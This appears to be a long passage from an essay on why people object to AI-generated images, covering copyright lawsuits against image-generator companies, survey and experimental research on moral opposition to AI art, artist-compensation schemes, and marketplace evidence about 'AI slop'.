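A cartoonist whose name appears in one of the fake *New Yorker* signatures that May reported on could object even if the drawing looked nothing like their work and no developer had trained a model on that work. Readers may think less of the cartoonist because of a bad joke, or an editor may wonder whether the cartoonist's real submissions are fake.

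US copyright law offers artists little help when work is falsely attributed to them, although Britain's copyright Act gives them a right against it. American artists would more likely rely on claims of false endorsement, which means misleading people into thinking someone approved a product, or on state laws against using a person's name commercially.

Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects the information that identifies a work's author, and some people suing AI companies have tried to use it. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a broad reading of that section, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling.

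### Lost work

In 2022 artists could only predict how AI would affect their jobs, but there is now some evidence. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 writers, translators and illustrators in January 2024, and 26% of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Those most worried about AI were probably more likely to answer. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu avoided that problem in *Who Is AI Replacing?* by counting job advertisements on a large freelancing website. They estimate that image generators reduced advertisements for image-creation jobs by 17%, compared with jobs that AI could not easily do.

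A fall in advertisements on one website does not show how much income artists lost overall. Losing a job to a machine also does not give anyone a copyright claim, just as portrait painters could not have sued the first photographers for competing with them. Illustrators are in an unusual position because developers used illustrators' pictures to build the machine. An artist who could accept competition from a new tool may still object to the use of their work to build it without pay.

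### Is training a kind of learning?

The best reply to the artists is that a generator learns from pictures and does not keep them. Developers trained the first public version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, on roughly two billion pictures, and the resulting file was about four gigabytes. That leaves about two bytes per picture, enough for two letters of text, so the file cannot contain all two billion pictures, however well they are compressed. The model mostly retains patterns that many pictures share, such as how light falls on water. Human artists also absorb such patterns from other people's work, and nobody expects them to pay for it.

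*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, found some exceptions to this average. The researchers chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, because the model was most likely to copy those, and generated 500 images from each picture's caption. They recovered close copies of only about 100 of the 350,000.

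A student can learn from a painting by looking at it, but the developer of an image generator has to download a file, which makes a copy in the ordinary legal sense. "Learning is not copying" therefore describes most of what is in the finished model well, but it poorly describes how developers built it. In the United States, developers usually need fair use to excuse those first copies.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed, in cases about books, over whether training AI is comparable to human learning. William Alsup, ruling on the training of Anthropic's models, said the authors' complaint was no different from objecting that teaching children to write well would produce competing books. He found that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria rejected the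 comparison in a case against Meta, reasoning that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with hardly any time or effort.

Chhabria still ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm to their market. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, stresses that the decision rested on this lack of evidence and did not approve AI training in general.

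Artists make Chhabria's point about scale too. A student who learns from Mara's foxes needs years of practice and can then draw only so many, while a generator can produce thousands in an afternoon for people who have never practised. Quantity often changes how we judge something, so a million acts of learning may not be harmless even if one is. Most people would mind a company recording when everyone in the city comes home, though few mind a neighbour noticing when they do.

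The argument from consent is harder to bring to court. Artists who posted their portfolios knew that other artists would study them, and accepted this because they had learned the same way. They had not agreed to help build a commercial product that might replace them. That seems a fair account of what they expected, but copyright has never let artists stop people from learning from their published work. The lack of consent therefore matters in law only because training involves making copies.

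Market substitution is the artists' strongest legal argument, since judges have to consider the market when they assess fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) identifies the critical issue in the pending cases as whether the models encourage new expression or substitute for the works they learned from. But most of the new pictures do not copy any particular artist's work. Copyright normally protects Mara from people who copy her foxes, not from people who draw better or cheaper ones. She would need a judge to accept that a flood of original pictures counts as harm if someone copied hers to make it possible.

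A recent appeals court decision somewhat helps artists' copyright claims. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters, whose legal research material a rival had used to train a competing product, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But the rival's product was a search tool, and the judges said explicitly that the case was not about generative AI. Copyright lawyers still expect people to test the reasoning in generative AI cases, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

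### Andersen v. Stability AI

In August 2024, Sookman (2024) counted about 26 copyright cases over AI in the United States. Two years later, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted 139. The oldest case over pictures began in January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. They hope to represent a large class of artists. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists their claims, which include training without permission, pictures "in the style" of the artists, and commercial use of their names.

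Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists try again. In August 2024 he allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he found two of the artists' theories plausible: that the model is itself an infringing copy because it contains their works in a transformed form, and that distributing the model amounts to distributing the works. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Orrick has not found that the works are in the model. He said he would return to the question when he had evidence.

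He also let the artists pursue Midjourney for false endorsement, partly because its founder had publicised a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the program could supposedly imitate. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) summarises a later ruling that treats the content of the training data as irrelevant to the false endorsement claim. An artist could in principle lose a claim about training and still win one about the use of their name, or the reverse.

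The artists are still waiting for a decision on fair use. On 17 February 2027, Orrick will hear arguments for summary judgment, which would settle claims without a trial, and he is due to consider whether the three artists can represent the others. He had planned the summary judgment hearing for November 2026 but postponed it at Andersen's request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

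### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. The court never ruled on whether developers may train on other people's pictures, though it had seemed likely to. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom and dropped that part of its case, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty also dropped its copyright claims about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced.

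Getty's remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids people to import knowingly. On 4 November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith ruled that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. Orrick had found the opposite theory plausible in California, but he was considering the artists' allegations, while Smith was ruling after a trial and under a different statute.

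Getty won a small part of its case. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark, and Smith found that this infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* adds that she held Stability responsible, rather than the person who typed the prompt. Like the cartoonists' signatures, the watermark gave Getty a claim that did not depend on copyright.

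Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". In the transcript of that decision (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*), she says that no court has considered the question before and that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). It took this argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. Even if Getty wins, the court will not rule on whether training in Britain would be lawful, because Getty abandoned that claim.

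Getty is also suing Stability in California, where the judge has set a trial for January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, calling it a "bottomless pit of plagiarism". It was the first suit by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). Their examples include the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner Bros. filed its own suit that September, and the judge joined the cases two months later, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

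The studios have an advantage over most of the artists who protested on ArtStation. Copyright protects a distinctive character such as Chewbacca, so the studios can base their claims on the pictures Midjourney produces as well as the pictures it trained on. A freelance concept artist whose work is recognisable only by its lighting and brushwork has no such character to cite. Companies that own famous characters may therefore win protection that does little for working artists.

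Midjourney argues that training on protected pictures is fair use, and has asked to see how the studios use AI. It says that if they train models on unlicensed work for storyboards, this would show that the industry accepts the practice. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, a report for a Ukrainian news site, quotes the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, calling the request a "fishing expedition". The court granted only a small part of it, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*. Such a custom among studios would make their objection look less principled, though it would not make the copying lawful.

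Midjourney is trying to remove one of the claims before trial. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. Midjourney says the same reasoning protects it because nothing shows that it encouraged users to produce protected material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios answer that companies that intentionally promote infringement are still liable, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. This dispute is about Midjourney's responsibility for its users, so a ruling on it would not settle whether Midjourney could lawfully copy the films for training.

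The judge had sent the parties to mediation, with a deadline of 19 August 2026, but they were still preparing evidence after that date. On 29 September, a magistrate judge approved terms for giving the studios' lawyers a copy of all the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's model. Midjourney will copy the data into storage that the lawyers control, and the studios can then check which of their films and programmes it includes. Both sides had agreed to the terms, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), so the order is not a defeat for Midjourney. No court has yet decided whether Midjourney infringed the studios' copyright or whether fair use protects it.

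### Whether the AI label affects the verdict

Juries may hear some of these cases, and jurors could bring the public's dislike of AI pictures with them. *The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024) tested this with a simulated lawsuit over whether a defendant's picture infringed the copyright in a plaintiff's picture. The defendant's picture was the same for all participants, but only some were told it was AI-generated. Participants then judged its artistic merit, whether it infringed, and whether it was fair use.

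The AI description lowered the picture's rating for artistic merit, as in other label experiments. It also made participants significantly more likely to find that the picture infringed copyright and significantly less likely to accept it as fair use. Lee and Moshirnia call this an "AI litigation penalty" and recommend that courts take steps to reduce it.

Some of the penalty may be reasonable. Two artists can draw similar pictures by coincidence, and under US copyright law someone who never copied is not liable. Participants who hear that a generator made the picture may suspect that the plaintiff's work was in its training data, which makes coincidence less likely. But this suspicion would not explain why they rate the same picture lower in artistic merit, and it is only a weak reason to reject fair use, a defense that matters when someone has copied. To separate suspicion from prejudice,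 researchers could tell every participant that the defendant had seen the plaintiff's picture, and vary only whether the defendant then used a brush or a generator.

The result also applies more directly to some lawsuits than to others. Participants compared one picture with another, as jurors might compare a Midjourney image with a still of Chewbacca. Andersen's case is largely about what happened during training, and US judges usually make the final decision on fair use. The penalty may most affect individual artists who use AI openly and are sued over a single picture, since they would have to defend it before a jury that already thinks less of it.

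## Whether people would relent if the harms were removed

Suppose the artists win their lawsuits, and every company has to retrain its generators on pictures it has licensed and paid for. Some people who object to AI pictures would presumably stop objecting. Others might find a new reason to object, and we would suspect that the treatment of artists had never been what bothered them.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* summarises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which could explain why people might still object to AI pictures if the harms were removed. Haidt thinks that people usually reach a moral judgment through a fast emotional reaction and reason afterwards, mostly to defend it. In experiments, people condemned harmless violations of taboos about food or sex even when they could give no clear reason. If hostility to AI pictures works like this, someone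 who complains about training data is defending a judgment they had already made, and will look for another argument if that one fails.

### Who opposes AI, and how firmly

The psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues think that much of the opposition to AI is of this kind. The first of the four studies in their paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, measured the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, and moral language about AI surged after the launches of DALL-E and ChatGPT. But headlines show how journalists write, not what the public thinks, and a headline can contain moral language because it reports someone else's accusation, such as artists accusing a company of theft.

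The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose these uses. The share who opposed each use ranged from 6% to 44%.

The researchers looked for three signs that the opponents' view was a moral conviction. The most important is consequence insensitivity, which means opposing a practice however much good and however little harm it does. Another is quantity insensitivity, the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot. For example, one AI illustration in a magazine would be as bad as a hundred. The last is universalism, the view that a practice is wrong everywhere, even where people accept it. Most opponents showed these signs. In an early version of the paper, AI art is one of three uses, along with AI companions and legal AI, for which most opponents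 disregarded the possible risks and benefits.

However, the opponents who would never change their minds can still be a small share of the public. If they are just over half of all opponents, they make up about 22% of the public for a use that 44% oppose, and about 3% for a use that only 6% oppose. These figures also measure something different from Pew's question about a painting that turns out to be AI-made, because someone can like a painting less without thinking it was wrong to make it.

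### Principles and gut reactions

A refusal to weigh benefits can rest on a good reason rather than a gut reaction. Someone who thinks employers should not read their staff's private letters will not change their mind on hearing that it raises productivity. They would probably add that reading even one letter is wrong, and that it is wrong even in countries where it is common. This person shows all three signs of moral conviction and also has a good reason for objecting, which is that the staff did not agree to it.

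Many people object to AI pictures for a reason similar to the one in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), a philosophical paper that examines the artists' arguments and concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. A reader who accepts this conclusion should not change their mind because the generators are useful, since most people do not think that putting stolen goods to good use makes the theft acceptable.

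The survey question therefore does not address the artists' main grievance. Respondents are asked to imagine that AI turned out to be safe and beneficial, but not that the artists had agreed to the training. A respondent could imagine enormous benefits, assume that the companies still took the pictures without asking, and remain opposed. That answer would show that the benefits did not change the person's mind, but not whether asking the artists' permission would.

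Haidt's examples also differ from AI art because the experimenters wrote them so that nobody was harmed. People therefore had no harm to cite when they tried to justify their disgust, whereas opponents of AI art can cite illustrators who have lost work and artists whose pictures companies used without permission.

The study's best evidence for rationalisation is that people who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons for opposing it. If someone says they oppose AI because it makes mistakes, and also that they would oppose it if it worked perfectly, the mistakes cannot be their whole reason. But people often have more than one reason. An opponent of the death penalty may mention the execution of innocent people because this argument persuades others, and still oppose the death penalty if courts never made an error. To find out how much a stated reason contributes to someone's opposition,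 researchers would have to remove it and see whether the opposition weakens at all.

In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing to negotiate over AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralize things. Inzlicht, who introduces the essay, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority, even if a loud one.

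### One attitude behind many answers

The researchers also found that people's answers about different uses of AI rose and fell together. Someone who objected strongly to AI art was likely to object to chatbots, legal tools and companions too. The researchers explain this with a single latent factor, meaning one hidden quantity that they cannot measure directly but can infer from the pattern of answers. In simplified form:

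answer about one use = loading × general moral opposition to AI + whatever is specific to that use

The loading measures how strongly answers about a use reflect the general attitude, and a loading of 1 would mean that the attitude explained them completely. Suppose the loading is 0.8 for art and 0.7 for legal tools. If the two uses have nothing else in common, answers about them should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers compare such predictions with the actual correlations for every pair of uses, and a one-factor model described the answers best.

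The researchers infer that people have a general moral sentiment about AI and do not weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately. In the early version, they made the stronger claim that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalisations. A single factor is weak evidence for that order, because a shared reason would produce the same pattern. The same companies often make both chatbots and image generators, and they trained both on other people's work. Someone who distrusts those companies, or objects to how they collected the data, has the same reason to oppose both products.

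*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, with each person judging 12. Participants marked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. These five qualities predicted very accurately which uses the public would accept, which seems at first to contradict the idea of one general sentiment.

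The two results are compatible because one is mainly about differences between people and the other about differences between uses. If Carla rates every use of AI two points lower than Dev does, but both rate thanking an AI assistant above letting AI decide criminal sentences, then they differ in their general attitude to AI but both care what it is used for. So a person can dislike AI in general and still respond to the details, and licensed training might make a difference.

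Eriksson and colleagues' list of categories did not include art, though, and participants may have ticked "unnatural" simply to express dislike. They also ticked the qualities shortly before rating acceptability, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

People can say in a survey that they would never change their minds without giving anything up, so the researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had moralized AI more were less willing to use it. Each increase of one standard deviation in moralization, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its top sixth, was associated with 42% less AI use.

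Many opponents evidently meant what they said, and some kept to it for more than a year. But the task involved grading rather than art, and people who moralize AI may also expect it to grade badly. Like the survey question, the task offered them a benefit without addressing whatever they objected to. It shows that moralizers will give something up to avoid AI, as a person with a principle would.

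### What people think when they learn how AI art is made

Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, found that information about how a generator works affects people's reactions to AI art. Such information should matter little if people react first and find reasons later. Bara describes her three experiments, with 100 participants each, in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

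For the first, the researchers used DALL-E 3 to make 20 landscapes and 20 portraits in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. One prompt asked for fishing boats in shallow water with "loose brushstrokes". Half the participants saw the pictures without explanation. The others read a short text saying that the AI had learned from a large collection of art images and their descriptions, such as the artist's name, and could produce new images from prompts. Participants rated how morally acceptable it was to make such art with AI, to earn money or prestige from it, and to call it art. They also rated how much the pictures appealed to them.

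Participants who had read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone would gain money or acclaim from them. The text did not mention consent, payment or lawsuits. Participants may have worked out that the artists had probably not agreed to have their work in the collection, or realised how little the user had to do. Some may also have guessed that a text about training, followed by questions about morality, was meant to raise doubts.

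Bara writes that the appeal of the pictures did not change, and concludes that the text made people think about ethics rather than aesthetics. However, the abstract of the journal article, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, lists aesthetic appeal among the things the text reduced. So does a conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*. The moral result is safer to rely on because it appears in all three accounts.

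The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest change in appeal. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on an effect size is roughly 2 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.4 either way. The AI label reduced liking by about 0.2 in some of the larger experiments, and a change of that size could easily go undetected here.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that some of the AI pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised. This did not make the pictures more morally acceptable to people who had read how AI art is made. Although the result resembles consequence insensitivity, a seller's success does nothing for the artists whose work trained the generator, so it gave people no reason to drop an objection on those artists' behalf.

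The third experiment tested directly for a gut reaction. Participants saw AI-made and human-made Impressionist paintings, each with a category such as "AI art" and a word such as "good" or "bad". They had to press a button quickly if everything matched and do nothing if it did not. If people automatically think of AI art as bad, they should do better when "AI art" is paired with "bad" than with "good". The researchers found no reliable difference, and Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time.

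This is some evidence against the idea that the hostility starts as an intuition, but it is an average. If only a minority moralize AI, the average could hide their gut reactions. A moral objection to AI also might not make someone slower to connect a pretty painting of a beach with the word "good".

Knowledge could also lower acceptance for reasons that have little to do with morality. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it, because it seems magical to them. People's views on how ethical AI is did not explain the link. An explanation like the one Bara's participants read may therefore make AI seem less magical as well as raise doubts about the artists. Using AI, by contrast, seems to raise acceptance, since people with more personal experience of AI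 found its uses more acceptable in Eriksson and colleagues' survey.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Oldemburgo de Mello's and Bara's findings can both be true. A shopper may have no opinion about eggs until they learn how battery hens live, and then refuse to buy battery eggs however large the discount. A researcher who asked only about discounts would call them insensitive to consequences. But they changed their mind for a reason, and they may be happy to buy free-range eggs.

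Researchers could test whether objections to AI art work this way by showing everyone the same pictures and varying the description of the generator. The table gives the predictions for people who initially oppose AI art.

| What participants learn | If they object to the lack of consent | If they object to AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| The generator brings large benefits, but the company trained it without asking artists | Still opposed | Still opposed |
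| The company trained it only on work by artists who agreed and were paid | Much less opposed | Still opposed |

The survey of opponents tested something like the first row, but the two explanations make different predictions only in the second. A good experiment would also present some of the pictures as human work, to show how much of the gap between people's judgments of AI and human pictures disappears when the artists consent. It would measure liking separately from moral acceptability, because someone who thinks that only humans can be creative may find a licensed picture ethical and still not like it.

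### What happens when artists are paid

Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment so far, in *Generative AI and Artists*. They asked 168 people to imagine shopping for wall art and to choose repeatedly between two AI-made prints, or neither. The prints differed in image, material, price ($14.99 to $49.99) and what the artists received. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much buyers value each feature.

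People valued a print more if the artist whose style the AI had used received a percentage of each sale than if the artist received nothing. They also valued it more if the AI had used no particular artist's style. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style seemed to raise the value slightly, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Asked directly, 87% agreed that an artist should be fairly compensated if AI uses their style.

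So paying artists matters to buyers, at least when they imagine buying something. But the flat fee, the option most like a licence for training, had the weakest support. Every print was AI-made, so the experiment cannot show whether royalties would make people as willing to buy an AI print as a human one. People who oppose all AI art could have chosen neither print every time, and an average would not show how many did. On average, buyers would also pay $4.67 more for a print that used an artist's style, so they liked the imitation and wanted the artist to share the proceeds.

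Using one's own material does not remove every objection either. When Khan and colleagues tested a personalised generator, people gave the artist more credit but did not find the paintings more beautiful. However, the study did not test the effect of consent, because it did not compare a licensed generator with an unlicensed one.

Artists disagree about what would satisfy them. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* considered a generator trained on a "consensual dataset" more ethical than one trained on stolen work. The artist compared this to fan art, where tracing someone's drawing is taboo but building on a template its maker has shared is fine. Others in the study thought that using AI separates art from the artist, which permission would not change. In a survey for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), 51% of artists said they did not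 need compensation but cared about who was profiting from their work. The most common answer about fair compensation, given by 23%, was that the artist didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either, so a licence fee from a large company would not satisfy those artists.

Companies have also found it hard to build a generator that everyone accepts as fairly trained. Adobe trained its Firefly generator on its own stock library, but some contributors complained that they could not opt out, according to Creative Bloq's *Artists are collaborating with a new 'ethical' AI image generator*. The library also contained AI images, some of them made with Midjourney.

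The software company Kapwing tried a more generous arrangement with Tess, a marketplace it ran from May 2024 to January 2026. Each model on Tess imitated one named artist, who had consented and would receive half the revenue. Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* reports that the company wrote to 325 illustrators and about half replied. Of all those contacted, 6.5% joined, 20.8% were undecided and 22.4% firmly refused, more than three times the share that joined.

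Some of the artists who refused seemed opposed to any arrangement. One wrote, "There is no such thing as ethical AI, full stop," and others believed that art should be made by hand. But some had practical worries, such as a cigarette brand using their style, or the anger of other artists, who had attacked colleagues for showing an interest in AI. Tess also paid badly. It took in about $12,000 in 20 months, and no artist earned anything beyond the advance.

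Tess did not fully remove the original grievance either. Kapwing built each model by training Stable Diffusion further on the consenting artist's work, and Stable Diffusion is one of the generators that artists are suing over. An illustrator who objected only to training without consent could therefore still have turned Tess down.

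## AI slop and fatigue: too many pictures of the same kind

Even a generator trained only on licensed and paid-for work could fill people's feeds with pictures they never asked to see. People who complain about this usually call the pictures "slop", which was an insult long before image generators existed.

### How "slop" came to mean AI pictures

In the 1700s "slop" meant soft mud, and in the 1800s it came to mean food waste and then rubbish in general, according to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025). In the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other entertainment that they thought lazy and all alike. The earliest such post that Li and Banks found in a 4chan archive for *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) dates from February 2010. After DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022, people began using the word, already a complaint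 about sameness in human-made work, for AI pictures.

The programmer Simon Willison helped spread the new meaning of "slop" in May 2024. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), he compared the word to "spam", the name for unwanted email. He thought it rude to share AI output that nobody had reviewed, but added that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam.

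Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. The American Dialect Society voted for the same word on 9 January 2026. Zimmer (2026) notes in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before, but by 2025 people understood "slop" on its own.

Dictionary definitions of "slop" stress low quality, but people also use the word for pictures that look impressive. Even Shrimp Jesus, a much-mocked picture of Jesus merged with a shrimp, is photorealistic. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues (2026) describe three typical features of slop, which they think has no exact boundary. It looks skillfully made but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it can be mass-produced. The last two features concern how people make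 the pictures, so better image quality would not remove them.

Li and Banks examined what Reddit users mean by "AI slop", using 516 posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that contained the words. They sorted 305 under defects in the content, such as fused bodies, misspelt signs and cruelty to animals. Users complained in only 43 that there was too much of it or that it was repetitive, and expressed enjoyment in 68. One user praised a picture of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop".

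These counts probably understate how common boredom is. One of the six forums Li and Banks chose is devoted to AI failures, so its users naturally discuss mistakes. People who are bored are also less likely to post about it than people who have just seen something shocking, such as a video of kittens in a blender.

### What happened when CGTrader allowed AI models

People can scroll past a free picture without thinking much about what it is worth to them. Purchases are better evidence of how much people value pictures, and some online marketplaces now sell AI-generated work alongside human work.

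Rogelberg's *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (2026), published in Fortune in August, reports on CGTrader, which had started accepting AI-generated uploads about a year earlier. CGTrader sells 3D models, the digital objects that architects and game designers put into their own scenes, so its customers are buying parts for a picture rather than a finished one. The article's figures come from CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), which covers June 2025 to May 2026.

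| | AI-generated share |
|---|---|
| Models uploaded | 17.6% |
| Purchases | 2.6% |
| Revenue | 1.1% |

404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* says in its headline that "almost no one is buying them". But comparing uploads with purchases is misleading, because the uploads are one year's new models, while buyers can choose from the whole catalogue of more than two million, most of it older work by people.

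A fairer comparison would use AI's share of the whole catalogue, which CGTrader's headline figures don't include. We can estimate it roughly from the 18.5% growth in listings, if that figure covers the whole catalogue. For every 1,000 models at the start of the year, there would be 185 new ones, about 33 of them AI-made. That is just under 3% of the new total of 1,185, about the same as AI's share of purchases. The estimate ignores AI models uploaded earlier and models that sellers removed, but it suggests that a typical AI model may have sold about as often as a typical human one.

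The price difference is clearer. AI's shares of purchases and revenue imply that the average AI sale brought in about 42% as much as the average sale of a human-made model. Buyers may have refused to pay more, or sellers may have asked for less because the models cost little to make. AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to about 3.5% during the year.

Across the site, the number of models sold rose by 5.1%, but listings rose much faster and the average price fell by 9.7%. These figures imply that the average listing earned about a fifth less than a year before, which fits with CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026). AI uploads probably contributed, but they cannot explain most of the crowding, because listings would still have grown by about 15% without them, three times as fast as sales.

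When CGTrader surveyed its customers, 20% had tried AI-generated 3D models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. Its chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that buyers do not hate AI but want high quality, which for now mostly means human work. Quality matters especially in 3D printing, where a model with a gap in its surface may not print. Objections about quality should weaken as generators improve. Lasaite has reason to flatter the designers, who supply most of the catalogue. In the post announcing the figures, CGTrader thanked them and called the report a portrait of their work "holding up under pressure".

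### A stock-image site where AI pictures sold well

AI did much better on a large website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use to illustrate their pages. In December 2022, the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them. Every image cost the same. The site didn't allow AI images for some subjects, mainly because of legal concerns about brand names.

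That exception allowed Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, to estimate AI's effect on sales. They took the change in sales in subjects where AI images were allowed and subtracted the change in subjects where they were not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in demand for pictures.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) estimates that total image sales rose by 82% while sales of human-made images fell by 28%. At those rates, a subject that used to sell 100 images would now sell about 182, with 72 made by humans and 110 by AI. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell by 29%. The paper's 2025 version put the rise in total sales at only 39%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both versions found that buyers bought more images overall and fewer human-made ones.

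These buyers could see the AI label and paid no less for an AI image, yet they often chose one. In experiments the same label lowers ratings, but a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car may not care who made it. Thousands of readers then see the picture, though they had no say in choosing it. AI images can therefore sell well even if they irritate many of the people who have to look at them.

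### Unrequested pictures and filters

Some platforms also make the pictures themselves. In *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon* (1 August 2026), Foley reported complaints about platforms generating or editing photos without users' consent. A person can object to a single altered photo of themselves, so quantity is not the main problem here.

Other platforms, including Pinterest and TikTok, let users reduce the AI content they see. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, told an analyst that the company says "see less" and not "see none of" because no platform can detect every AI picture, according to Fast Company. Pinterest looks partly for markers in the image file, but Social Media Today points out that taking a screenshot can remove them. Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos* reports that TikTok has more than 1.3 billion videos with an AI label.

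That figure measures how much AI content there is, not how many people want to avoid it. The best evidence of how users respond comes from LinkedIn, which added a "seems like AI slop" button in July 2026. More than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, reported a 40% fall in views of such content. But LinkedIn posts are mostly text, and someone who flags one annoying post may not want to avoid AI content altogether.

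Users also doubt that such controls work. Some people in Li and Banks's sample still saw slop after clicking "not interested" hundreds of times or deleting a decade of viewing history.

### Boredom and the effort of checking

Marketers have started to call the public's weariness "AI fatigue". Neil Patel, who co-founded a marketing agency, says in PR Daily's *The AI backlash is getting louder* that the internet filled up with AI content and "the novelty disappeared". He is describing boredom, but people who say they are tired of AI pictures can also mean that they are tired of checking what is real, or that they can no longer learn anything about the person who made a picture by looking at it.

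Repetition bores people whether or not they know that AI made the pictures. Reddit users complained about seeing the same cartoon cat in slightly different plots, and Goldberg found that the AI images on the stock site were concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics. The total variety on the site may still have grown, as the 2025 version found, because the AI images added to the existing ones and human artists moved into niches. A new style would relieve the boredom, at least until it was widely copied.

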